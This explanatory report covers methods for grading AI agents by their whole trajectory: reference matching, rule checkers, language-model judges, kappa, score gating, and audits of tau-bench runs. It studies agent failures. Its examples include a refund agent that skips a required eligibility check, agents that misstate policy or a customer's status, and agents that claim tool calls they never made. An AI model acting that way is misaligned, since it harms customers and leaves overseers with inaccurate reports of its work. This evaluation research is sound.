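# Grading AI agents by their whole trajectory: process scores and the biases of language-model judges

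## What an agent's trajectory is and how runs are graded

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a shop's order database or a command line, and reading their results. Ordinary software called the harness passes the model's calls to the tools and returns the results. Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know whether its runs go well. The easiest way to find out is outcome grading, which checks how a run ended, for example whether the code passed its tests or the right refund went out. Trajectory grading scores how the run reached its end, step by step or as a whole. It needs a grader that can read a long record, and since human experts are slow and expensive, that grader is often another language model.

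The record in question is the trajectory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes it in essence as

τ = (g, s₁, …, sₙ, a), with each step sᵢ = (hᵢ, cᵢ, oᵢ)

where g is the request and a is the final reply. Within a step, h is the reasoning that the model wrote down before acting, c is the tool call with its arguments, and o is what the tool returned. The written reasoning needs some caution, because a model's explanation does not always match how it reached its decision. *GroundEval* (2026), a rule-based scoring system, leaves it out for that reason and scores only what an outsider can observe.

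*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a second definition, in which the trajectory is one long string of messages from the model and its environment, in the order they appeared. At each step the model reads everything that came before, which is why early mistakes matter so much. An error at step two is part of the input at step twenty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same thing, and *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking model judges, calls a single step a "span".

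### One refund, two runs

Mohammadi's test environment simulates a customer-support desk. In one example, a customer asks for a refund. Under the shop's written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before sending any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply. Suppose the order came to €120 and the customer is entitled to a full refund.

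| Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Verify the customer |
| Look up the order: €120 | Look up the order: €120 |
| Read the refund policy | Read the refund policy |
| Check eligibility: €120 authorised | (no check) |
| Refund €120 | Refund €120 |
| Reply to the customer | Send the same reply |

Nothing stops the agent on the right, because the refund tool will pay out up to the order total on any order that exists and has not already had a refund. Mohammadi built it that way because real payment systems do the same.

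The shortcut did no harm here because the customer was owed a full refund. But the agent paid without knowing that. An agent that takes the same shortcut would also send €120 to a customer whose refund window closed last month, and would pay too much if the shop charged a restocking fee.

### Checking only the end

Benchmarks check outcomes in three common ways, and the faulty run passes all of them.

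An answer match compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) could use exact string matching because every answer in its set of school problems was a whole number. Exact matching is less reliable for messier answers. Anthropic describes a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. For the refund, the stored answer would be something like "refunded, €120". Both runs end with the same reply, so both match.

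A final-state match checks the records that the agent changed rather than its reply. This catches an agent that announces a flight booking when the database contains no reservation. The benchmark tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, relies on this method. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) explains that the tau2-bench scorer compares the database after the conversation with a gold annotation, which is the benchmark author's record of the correct final state or required actions. After either refund run, the database holds one refund of €120 on the right order. The eligibility check only reads data, so skipping it doesn't change the database. A gold annotation could catch the omission by listing the check as a required action, but that would be grading part of the path.

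A test suite runs small programs against the finished work. SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects, accepts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the previously passing ones still do. Tests for the support desk might check that a refund exists, that it matches the amount the policy allows, and that the customer received a reply, and the faulty run passes all of them.

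More thorough checks of the end state would not help, because the end state is correct. Mohammadi notes that agents also succeed through broken procedure on established benchmarks, so the problem is not limited to the invented shop.

A program that reads the trajectory finds the fault immediately. Mohammadi's rule checker flags any refund with no passing eligibility check on record. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and rules that prescribe a route can be too strict. *DynSTEER* (2026), a trajectory-evaluation method, starts from the observation that many tasks have several valid routes, so a grader that compares every run with one reference path will mark down agents that sensibly took another.

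### What a language-model judge reads and returns

Gold annotations exist in benchmarks but not at a working support desk, where nobody has written down the correct final database for a customer who got in touch this morning. According to Im, such services instead use a language-model judge, a model prompted to read an answer or a trajectory and return a verdict or score.

Set-ups differ considerably in what the judge reads. Mohammadi ran two kinds of judge, one that reads only the request and the final reply, and one that reads every step, laid out as thought, call and result, and is told to check each step against the shop's procedure. Both prompts include that procedure and a list of possible fault types. The step-reading judge returns its reasoning, a verdict of faulty or not, the number of the first bad step, the type of fault, and a confidence from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1. The reasoning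 comes first so that the model writes it before committing to a verdict.

The reply-only judge receives the same text for both refund runs, so it cannot tell them apart, however capable its underlying model is.

Im's main judge falls between these designs. It reads the conversation, the tool calls and the first 600 characters of each tool result, but it doesn't see the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. A variant also receives the company's policy document. Both return pass or fail with a rationale. With limits like these, a judge may miss a fault because the relevant line was missing from its input, so a missed fault is not necessarily the model's error.

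Judges also differ in whether they receive one run or several. In single scoring, the judge grades one run. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) includes a fairly complete example of a prompt for this. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the request, the agent's tool calls with their results, the final response, and a reference trajectory that the prompt describes as one possible solution. It returns a completion verdict (yes, partial or no), a score from 0 to 10, a short reason, and true-or-false answers on whether the agent chose sensible tools, called them in a sensible order and used their results correctly.

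In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) extends this to several anonymous search-agent runs at once. Its prompt instructs the judge to score each run from 0 to 2 on five dimensions, such as whether the agent stopped searching at the right time, and then rank all the runs.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs. Single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but their number grows quickly. Ten agents make 45 pairs for every task, and 50 make 1,225.

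In the refund example, a judge that reads both trajectories side by side has a good chance of noticing that one is missing the check. But if both runs skip the check, the judge will still pick a winner or call a tie, so a comparison alone cannot establish that either run was acceptable.

### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge reads 100 refund runs, of which 20 skip the eligibility check. It flags 15 of those 20, and also 8 of the 80 clean runs.

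Its recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It also flags 8 of the 80 clean runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15 out of 23, or about 65%. The 5 faulty runs it missed are false passes, evaluators' term for runs that human graders failed and the automatic grader passed.

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since a judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Precision depends on how common faults are, and test sets often contain a far higher share of faults than ordinary traffic does. If the same 20 faulty runs are part of a set of 1,000 runs instead of 100, the same judge still catches 15 of them. But at a 10% false-alarm rate it now also flags 98 of the 980 clean runs, and precision drops from 65% to about 13%.

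Real judges show drops of this size. Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test set contained a fault, and about 85% of the runs that the reply-only judge flagged were faulty. Mohammadi calculates that this judge's precision would be 9% if 5% of runs were faulty.

Often there is no certain answer key, only two graders, say a human expert and a model. The obvious measure is how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters graders who pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

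κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives a pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same raw agreement between two graders can give very different values of kappa, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. If two graders each pass 90 of 100 runs and agree on 84, kappa is only about 0.11. Graders who passed 90% of runs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18. If each grader had passed only 50 runs and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

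In Im's study, two people labelled 120 customer-service runs for compliance with company policy and agreed on 65.0% of them. After they met to settle on a clearer criterion and labelled the runs again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.306. Both people had started to answer "compliant" more often, which by kappa's formula raised the agreement expected by chance from roughly 49% to 63%.

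Im had anticipated this problem and also computed Gwet's AC1, a related statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and is more reliable when most verdicts fall on one side. AC1 rose from 0.315 before the meeting to 0.595 after it. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the verdicts were.

### From mathematics to agents

The distinction between grading final answers and grading steps developed in research on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on grade-school word problems, giving some models feedback only on the final answer and others feedback on the steps. In the simplest comparison, final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for answer-only training and 22.3% for models trained to imitate human-written solutions.

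Uesato and colleagues also had people look for mistakes in the steps of solutions that reached the right answer. Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly against the final answer, even the best had at least one bad step in 12.4% of such solutions, compared with 3.8% for the best method with step feedback. These figures are uncertain, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must see the error and 22.8% if one is enough. The study also complicates the case for step labels, because training against a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) cut the error to 5.5%, even though that reward model had learned only from final answers.

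*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to harder, competition-style problems and a much larger scale. The OpenAI team collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying those probabilities gave a score for the whole solution. When this model picked the best of many candidate solutions, it chose a correct one on 78.2% of test problems, clearly beating a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two models had learned from different data, the team repeated the test with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and step feedback again did better. They also noted that checking only final answers gives full credit to solutions that get there by wrong reasoning, a weakness the refund example shares.

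Since then the need for human step labels has shrunk, at least in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model learned to find faulty steps from outcome feedback alone and outperformed a specialised step checker many times its size. This can work partly because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. But the skipped eligibility check did not harm the outcome, so outcome feedback would have taught the agent that skipping it was fine.

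Model judges came from research on chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human votes on open-ended answers, which have no answer key. They had GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' replies to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. The study also recorded several judge biases, but agreement was high enough for the method to spread quickly. However, the study tested only the judging of chat replies, with no tool calls to inspect.

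The question became pressing when agents began long runs with tools, because an agent changes real records as it works and, as Anthropic points out, its mistakes can spread and compound from one turn to the next. Grading the record of a run is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI offers it to developers so they can see why an agent succeeded or failed. Failed runs are also worth reading, because a wrong result may still contain evidence of where the process went wrong, according to *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents.

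## Methods for turning a trajectory into a score

The simplest way to score a trajectory is to compare its tool calls with those of a reference run that somebody has already accepted as correct. For the refund, the reference would be the correct run from the support desk, which has six calls, counting the reply. The faulty run makes five of those six.

### Matching against one reference run

The agentevals package from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has four modes for matching an agent's calls against a reference. Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order, and unordered mode requires the same calls in any order. Superset mode requires every reference call but allows extra ones. Subset mode allows only calls that appear in the reference but doesn't require all of them.

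Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* adds an in-order match, which requires every reference call in the right order but allows extra calls between them. It also defines trajectory precision, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and trajectory recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Both describe the calls in a single run and are unrelated to a judge's precision and recall.

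The table applies these measures to the faulty refund run and to two others. In one, the agent pays the refund before checking eligibility. In the other, it does everything correctly and also looks up whether the parcel arrived.

| Measure | No eligibility check | Pays, then checks | Correct, plus a parcel lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Unordered | Fail | Pass | Fail |
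| Superset | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Subset | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| In-order | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Trajectory precision | 5/5 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Trajectory recall | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Outcome check | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The faulty run passes subset matching because the agent made no calls outside the reference. Its recall is 0.83, but the formula weighs all calls equally, so an agent that made every check but didn't send the reply would get the same score. The run that pays before checking passes every measure that ignores order, even though its check came too late to stop a wrong payment.

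Strict matching fails some good runs only because of their order, such as one in which the agent swaps two independent lookups. The extra parcel lookup is also harmless, but the run that includes it fails strict, unordered and subset matching and loses some trajectory precision. If extra calls are allowed, that run passes, but so does one in which the agent does all six steps and then sends the customer an unauthorised voucher.

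Mode names vary between products. In Future AGI's *Trajectory Match*, "subset" requires every expected action to appear in the run and "superset" forbids unexpected ones, the reverse of LangChain's usage. The faulty refund run would fail subset matching in one product and pass it in the other.

Developers also have to decide when two tool calls count as the same. LangChain's AgentEvals package requires identical arguments by default, so a weather lookup for "SF" does not match one for "San Francisco". The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, explains how to ignore arguments or supply a custom comparison for a particular tool. Ignoring arguments would be a bad idea for refunds, because a refund on the wrong order would then match a refund on the right one.

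### Allowing for several good routes

Using several reference trajectories would avoid penalising some of the good runs that differ from a single reference. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) generates them by program. People first record which tools depend on the results of others, and an algorithm then lists every order of calls that respects those dependencies. One task, making slides about popular films with four tools, has five acceptable paths. The grader follows the agent call by call and drops each path that no longer matches. In the refund procedure, each step must follow the one before it, so there is only one path, and the faulty run leaves it at the fourth call.

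Efficiency can be scored in different ways even when every acceptable path is known. CORE, an earlier benchmark discussed in *DetourBench* (2026), stores a set of hand-verified paths for each task. To score a run, it takes the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the run and divides that path's length by the run's length. If the run is shorter than every acceptable path, the score is undefined. This happens with the faulty refund run, which makes five calls when the shortest acceptable path has six. DetourBench instead compares each successful run with a fixed lower bound on the number of actions any legal route needs. Five models solved eight of its 25 tasks on every attempt but still differed in the number of actions they took.

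*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a program that works out the required steps from example runs instead of requiring someone to write them down. It takes two to ten runs known to be correct and merges them into one graph, treating screens that look or mean the same as a single state. States that every route to the end passes through, which compiler engineers call dominators, are essential, and all others are optional. For example, if the task is to open a code editor and search some files, a loading screen may appear in only some of the runs, so the program treats it as optional. A new run passes if it contains the essential states in order, with anything in between, and ends in the right state.

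If all the example refunds include an eligibility check, the faulty run covers five of six essential states, or 83%. The usual threshold is 100%, so that run fails. The run with the parcel lookup passes.

In a small test, the program was given three example runs and correctly classified the other 25, of which 14 were failures. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The program was less good at explaining failures, correctly identifying whether the agent or the software under test was at fault in 9 of the 14. The test mainly shows that the mechanism works, because the bug was artificial (a missing editor extension).

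The score depends heavily on which runs are chosen as examples. If a fifth of good runs take a different but valid route, the chance that none of three examples takes it is 0.8³, or about 51%. In that case, the program may treat steps on the common route as essential and fail agents that skip them. The program could also wrongly treat the eligibility check as optional, because the faulty refund run passes every outcome check and a developer who collects examples by outcome could easily include it. *AgentLens* (2026), by Sahoo and colleagues, also merges passing runs into a reference, for coding agents.

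### Fixed rules and subgoals

A rule checker needs only the rules and a record of the agent's calls, not a reference run. The checker in *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each call could run, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any earlier result the call relies on is available, and the explicit preconditions hold. It records the position of the first call that fails. It gives full credit to unusual routes that work, because it doesn't score the choice of route.

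Counting invalid calls as well as successes can change which agent looks best. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which tool calls alter a simulated environment, GPT-5.4 had its highest success rate, 69%, when it followed an unverified plan. But only 48% of those runs had no invalid calls, compared with 94% when a model checked the plan before the agent started.

The faulty refund run gets a perfect score if the checker knows only the tool's preconditions, because the refund tool accepts the payment. The agent broke a rule in the shop's written procedure. With that rule added to the preconditions, the first invalid call is the refund, the fourth of five calls. One measure used by Rezaeian and colleagues divides the number of valid calls before the first error by the length of the run, which here gives 3/5, or 0.6. They treat procedure-aware evaluation, which looks for successful runs that violate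 a task's procedure, as a separate approach.

Writing procedural rules by hand takes time. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and model judges to check whether the agent followed them. For an airline's customer-service agent in tau2-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. In one run, a customer asked the agent to find clashing reservations and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the correct two and received full marks on the benchmark.

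AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. The agent had put text and a tool call in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and had not looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. It had also told the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. The missing confirmation could matter, since a tool call can fail silently. The remark about the itinerary is a weaker reason to mark the agent down. Literal rule checking penalises good runs like this one, as well as good runs in situations the rule's author did not foresee, such as a refund that a manager has already approved.

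Subgoals are a looser kind of rule. AgentBoard, another benchmark that *DetourBench* discusses, measures progress through subgoals that annotators wrote for each task. This distinguishes an agent that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first, while outcome grading gives both zero. In the refund example, the score depends on which subgoals are listed. If the list includes "eligibility confirmed", the faulty run completes five of six subgoals. If it includes only results (customer identified, order found, money sent, customer informed), the run completes all four.

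A good run loses credit if the agent legitimately bypasses a subgoal, for example because the customer has already supplied the information a lookup would have returned. ToolSandbox also lists states and events that must never occur. Such a list could include "refund sent without an eligibility check".

### Scoring by rubric

With a rubric, a language-model judge answers general questions about the run, so nobody has to prepare a path or list of subgoals for each task. *Choosing Before Acting* uses a prompt that asks the judge whether the agent completed the task. The prompt instructs the judge to accept different tools or a different order if they satisfy the request, to ignore small differences in tool names, and to penalise missing required steps, unsupported conclusions and stopping too early.

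That flexibility helps the judge accept good runs that matching rejects. In one example on PyPI, a judge accepts "SF" in place of "San Francisco" without special instructions. But for the faulty refund, the rubric gives reasons both for and against a good score, because the agent completed the task and skipped a required step. The judge can only identify the step as required if somebody gives it the shop's procedure.

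### TRACE and its evidence bank

In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) developed TRACE, a rubric method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They were motivated by the effort that reference runs require. GTA, a benchmark of questions that involve tools and images, stores one reference run per question, but they found that the same question often has several good runs. Annotating all of them soon becomes impractical. Five independent lookups can be made in 120 different orders, and alternative tools add more possible runs.

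TRACE builds what Kim and colleagues call an evidence bank. After each step t, the program adds a record of the tool, its input and its output:

eₜ = (aₜ, iₜ, oₜ), Eₜ = {e₁, …, eₜ}

The judge works from this structured list, which grows with every step, instead of an undivided transcript. It scores three things.

Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that the answer needed. After a run ends with a correct answer, the judge picks the smallest set of records from which the answer follows, and the score is the number of records in that set divided by the number in the whole bank. An agent that made ten calls and needed seven gets 0.7. The score measures waste among the calls the agent made, but not whether an entirely different route would have been shorter.

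To measure hallucination, the judge checks whether the agent's written reasoning at each step t follows from Eₜ₋₁, the evidence collected before that step. A run's hallucination score is the share of steps where the reasoning does not follow.

Adaptivity applies only when a tool fails. The agent gets credit if its next step acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

None of the three scores measures whether a step is missing. In the faulty refund run, no tool failed, so there is no adaptivity score. The run wastes nothing, and a judge that considers the eligibility check unnecessary for the answer "refunded, €120" would rate the faulty run as more efficient than the correct one. The hallucination score could expose the fault only if the agent wrote something that the bank contradicts or doesn't support, such as "the eligibility check has passed".

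To test TRACE on runs with known flaws, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the steps of GTA's reference runs into other valid sequences and then insert unnecessary calls, unsupported reasoning, or a failed tool followed by a recovery. Three language models had to agree that each result was valid, and a person who checked a sample of their verdicts agreed with 98.79%. The resulting set, Meta-GTA, contains 761 runs, of which 168 are clean. A second set, Meta-m&m's, has 735 runs and tests only efficiency.

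The comparison was with the same models judging the whole run without an evidence bank. These are the accuracies on Meta-GTA, in percent:

| Judge model | Efficiency, plain | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain | Hallucination, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

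The bank clearly helps with efficiency, especially for small models. For hallucination, the gains range from seven points for Llama 3.3 70B to almost nothing for o3-mini, and on adaptivity GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the bank. The high percentages also need careful reading because they count correct verdicts on individual steps. In a five-step run with one inserted flaw, a judge that never flags anything is right about four steps and scores 80%.

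TRACE did well on the problem that motivated it. When several correct and efficient runs differed only in the order of their calls, GPT-4.1 with TRACE gave them an average efficiency of 96.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The closest score from an earlier method, PIPA, averaged 84.0 with a standard deviation of 7.2, though PIPA was designed to measure the consistency between one state and the next, which is slightly different.

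Kim and colleagues then graded working agents. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both answered about 53% of GTA's questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 recovered from 81% of tool failures, compared with 63% for o3-mini. Mistral 7B had an almost perfect hallucination score but an accuracy of 1.5%, because it had mostly given up early, before it could write anything unsupported.

Some scoring methods deduct points from good runs by design. TRACE counts background knowledge as hallucination, even when it is true, because it tests whether the agent relied on its tools. It also counts double-checking as waste, so an agent that looked up its reservations again after a cancellation might lose efficiency points. AgentPex, however, deducted points from the airline agent for not doing this check.

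### Agent GPA and its separate judges

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, give each part of the rubric to a different judge. The team, mostly at the data company Snowflake, published the framework in October 2025 and named it after goal, plan and action. It has five criteria:

- Goal Fulfillment: whether the agent's actions satisfied the request.
- Plan Quality: whether the plan was a good way to reach the goal.
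- Plan Adherence: whether the agent did what it had planned.
- Logical Consistency: whether each step followed from the earlier ones, and whether the agent obeyed its instructions and dealt with errors.
- Execution Efficiency: whether the run contained redundant or wasted steps.

Two more judges examine tool use. Tool Selection covers which tools the agent chooses, and Tool Calling covers the arguments, the preconditions and how the agent interprets the results.

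The faulty refund run would score well on Goal Fulfillment and Execution Efficiency. It should score lower on Logical Consistency for skipping the eligibility check if the shop's procedure is part of the agent's instructions. Its Plan Adherence score depends on the plan the agent wrote beforehand. If that plan didn't include an eligibility check, the agent followed it perfectly, and the fault belongs under Plan Quality.

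Jia and colleagues tested the judges on TRAIL/GAIA, a set of 117 runs in which experts had marked the errors. In these runs, a manager agent and a search agent answer difficult questions by browsing the web and reading files. The researchers used half of the runs to develop the prompts and the other 59, with 281 marked errors, to test the judges. All the judges were based on Claude Sonnet 4. Three people checked whether any judge had found each error and whether it had cited the right step. The baseline was TRAIL's own single judge, with a description of the agent system added to its prompt.

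| Severity | Marked errors | Agent GPA found | Agent GPA located | Single judge found | Single judge located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 46 (81%) | 39 (68%) | 13 (23%) | 10 (18%) |
| Medium | 95 | 92 (97%) | 83 (87%) | 39 (41%) | 36 (38%) |
| High | 129 | 129 (100%) | 118 (91%) | 102 (79%) | 92 (71%) |
| All | 281 | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |

Jia and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to splitting the work, but the judges' prompts also included one or two labelled examples, which may have contributed.

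The 95% is the recall of the whole group, which counts an error as caught if any one judge notices it. False alarms add up in the same way. If six judges each independently flagged 10% of clean runs, together they would flag 47%. On the test runs, precision ranged from 37% for Plan Quality to 88% for Tool Calling. In a later revision, Jia and colleagues explain that the true figures are probably higher, because the experts had missed some errors and the judges' correct flags on those counted as mistakes. There were also only 14 planning errors to find.

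The revision also gives reason for caution about recall. Tool Calling's recall dropped from 96.9% to 78.6% with the same prompts when a stricter model took over deciding whether a judge had found an error.

Execution Efficiency was the most consistent judge in repeated runs, with an agreement of 0.93 (1 is perfect). But on a three-point scale it matched the human score on only 36% of the test runs, compared with 86% for Plan Adherence. Jia and colleagues suspect that it took off points for errors unrelated to efficiency, which would be unfair to efficient agents with other flaws. The planning judges also work only when the agent has written a plan, so for a coding agent that wrote none, the team could use only Logical Consistency, Execution Efficiency and Tool Calling.

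### Averaging and gating

A method that scores several dimensions must combine them to produce a single number, usually by averaging. The following example uses invented scores to compare the faulty refund run with one in which the agent followed every rule but repeated some lookups and wrote a confusing reply.

| Dimension | Faulty refund run | Clumsy but compliant run |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 |
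| Correct arguments | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clear reply | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average, with compliance as a gate | 0 | 0.78 |

The average ranks the agent that paid without checking above the one that checked, because the first agent's good marks elsewhere make up for the violation. A gate prevents this by setting the total to zero whenever a run fails a required condition. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses one for a manufacturing task in which agents prepare instructions for a cutting machine. If the tool would collide with or gouge the part, the agent scores zero, however close the simulated result is to the target shape. For other tasks, the benchmark uses weighted sums or the average of a yes-or-no checklist.

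One of several compromises is to give the important dimension more weight, as *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, does with the prevention of harm. If compliance counted for half of the total in the table, the clumsy run would rise to 0.86 and the faulty one would drop, but only to 0.50.

Another method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root of the product. With four scores of 1 and a compliance score of 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.84 and the geometric mean is 0.72. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses the geometric mean to judge whether an agent is ready for release. It also adds rules that block a release, because the mean can stay high even after the agent takes a prohibited action.

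*GroundEval* multiplies the combined score by (1 − v)², where v is the fraction of the run's tool calls that are violations. One violation in five calls leaves 64% of the score, while one in fifty leaves 96%. The same unauthorised payment therefore lowers the score much less in a long run than in a short one.

A strict gate has no such problem, but it treats all violations alike. An agent gets zero whether it skips the check on a refund the customer was owed or sends money to a stranger. Developers also can't see progress when an agent goes from five violations per run to one. A gate can also fail good work over a formality. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calculates the right values but saves them in "result.csv" when the grader checks for "results.csv".

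Gates also magnify grading errors. If a judge wrongly reports a violation, the average of the five equal dimensions in the table drops by 0.2, but a gated score drops to zero. If a run has to pass ten independent gates and each wrongly fails 2% of good runs, about 18% of good runs score zero.

The natural remedy is to gate only on serious violations and deduct points for the rest. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) counts low- and high-severity violations separately for this reason, and AgentPex limits a run's total to its lowest score on any critical criterion. This requires deciding which criteria are critical. In the airline run, AgentPex found four minor lapses of style, such as overly polite phrasing, and gave the agent 85 for its replies and 85 for the whole run.

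## Audits of passing runs: how often a correct result hides a bad path

Several research teams have applied methods like these to runs that a benchmark had marked as successful. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) audited customer-service agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It calls a run a "corrupt success" if the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way.

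In one of their cases, a simulated customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her account, which lists her as a regular member. It then transfers her to a human colleague with a summary that describes her as a Gold member and suggests an exception. The benchmark gave the run full marks because its reference annotation required only that the agent look up the customer and leave the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the summary could have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe.

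### Corrupt success on tau-bench

Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus call their framework Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and sending messages. Four checks then compare these actions with the tool results and the written policy.

| Check | What it compares | A violation from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results with what the agent told the customer | The agent gives 5 pm as the departure time of an 11 pm flight |
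| Policy faithfulness | The policy with what the agent said about it | The agent invents a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Policy compliance | The policy with what the agent did | The agent offers a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did with its tool calls | The customer agrees to a transfer and the agent never makes it |

The faulty refund run fails policy compliance, which covers missing checks as well as forbidden actions. It passes the other three, provided the agent never claims to have confirmed eligibility.

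Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six gives 1 or 0, and the framework multiplies them with the benchmark's own verdict:

gated success = success × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × respect for wishes × questions answered

Each check therefore acts as a gate. A corrupt success is a run with a success of 1 and a gated success of 0.

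Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge. It received the policy, the benchmark's reference information and the whole transcript, and had to name the turn where each fault occurred. In the table, the fourth column is calculated from the two before it. The last two columns give the share of tasks that an agent solved on all four attempts.

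| Agent and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | Four out of four | Four out of four, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

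The gate reverses one ranking. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi by seven points on ordinary success, but Kimi leads by eleven points when violations are counted.

Part of the steep fall in four-out-of-four reliability follows from arithmetic. An agent with a 58% chance of a clean success on each attempt, independent of the others, has only an 11% chance of four in a row. GPT-5 did better than that in retail, at 24%, presumably because some tasks are easier than others.

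The three agents also went wrong in different ways. In 78% of Kimi's airline violations, the agent misstated or broke policy. Mistral often got figures wrong, in one run quoting a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. GPT-5 often agreed to do something and then didn't make the tool call.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them, or 95%. In a separate sample of 150 judge assessments, they confirmed 89%. Errors at that rate would lower the percentages in the table only slightly.

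However, the review left out retail and covered only the 131 flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many corrupt runs the judge missed. These misses matter most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the lowest rate. If it was lenient towards its own runs, its true rate is above 27%, and the review did not include the runs it wrongly cleared.

Like other strict gates, this one ignores severity, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. In one of Mistral's runs, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. In one of Kimi's, the agent said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades. Each counts as one corrupt success. The 27 to 78% is therefore the share of successes with at least one violation of any severity, and the share that would have harmed a customer is probably much smaller.

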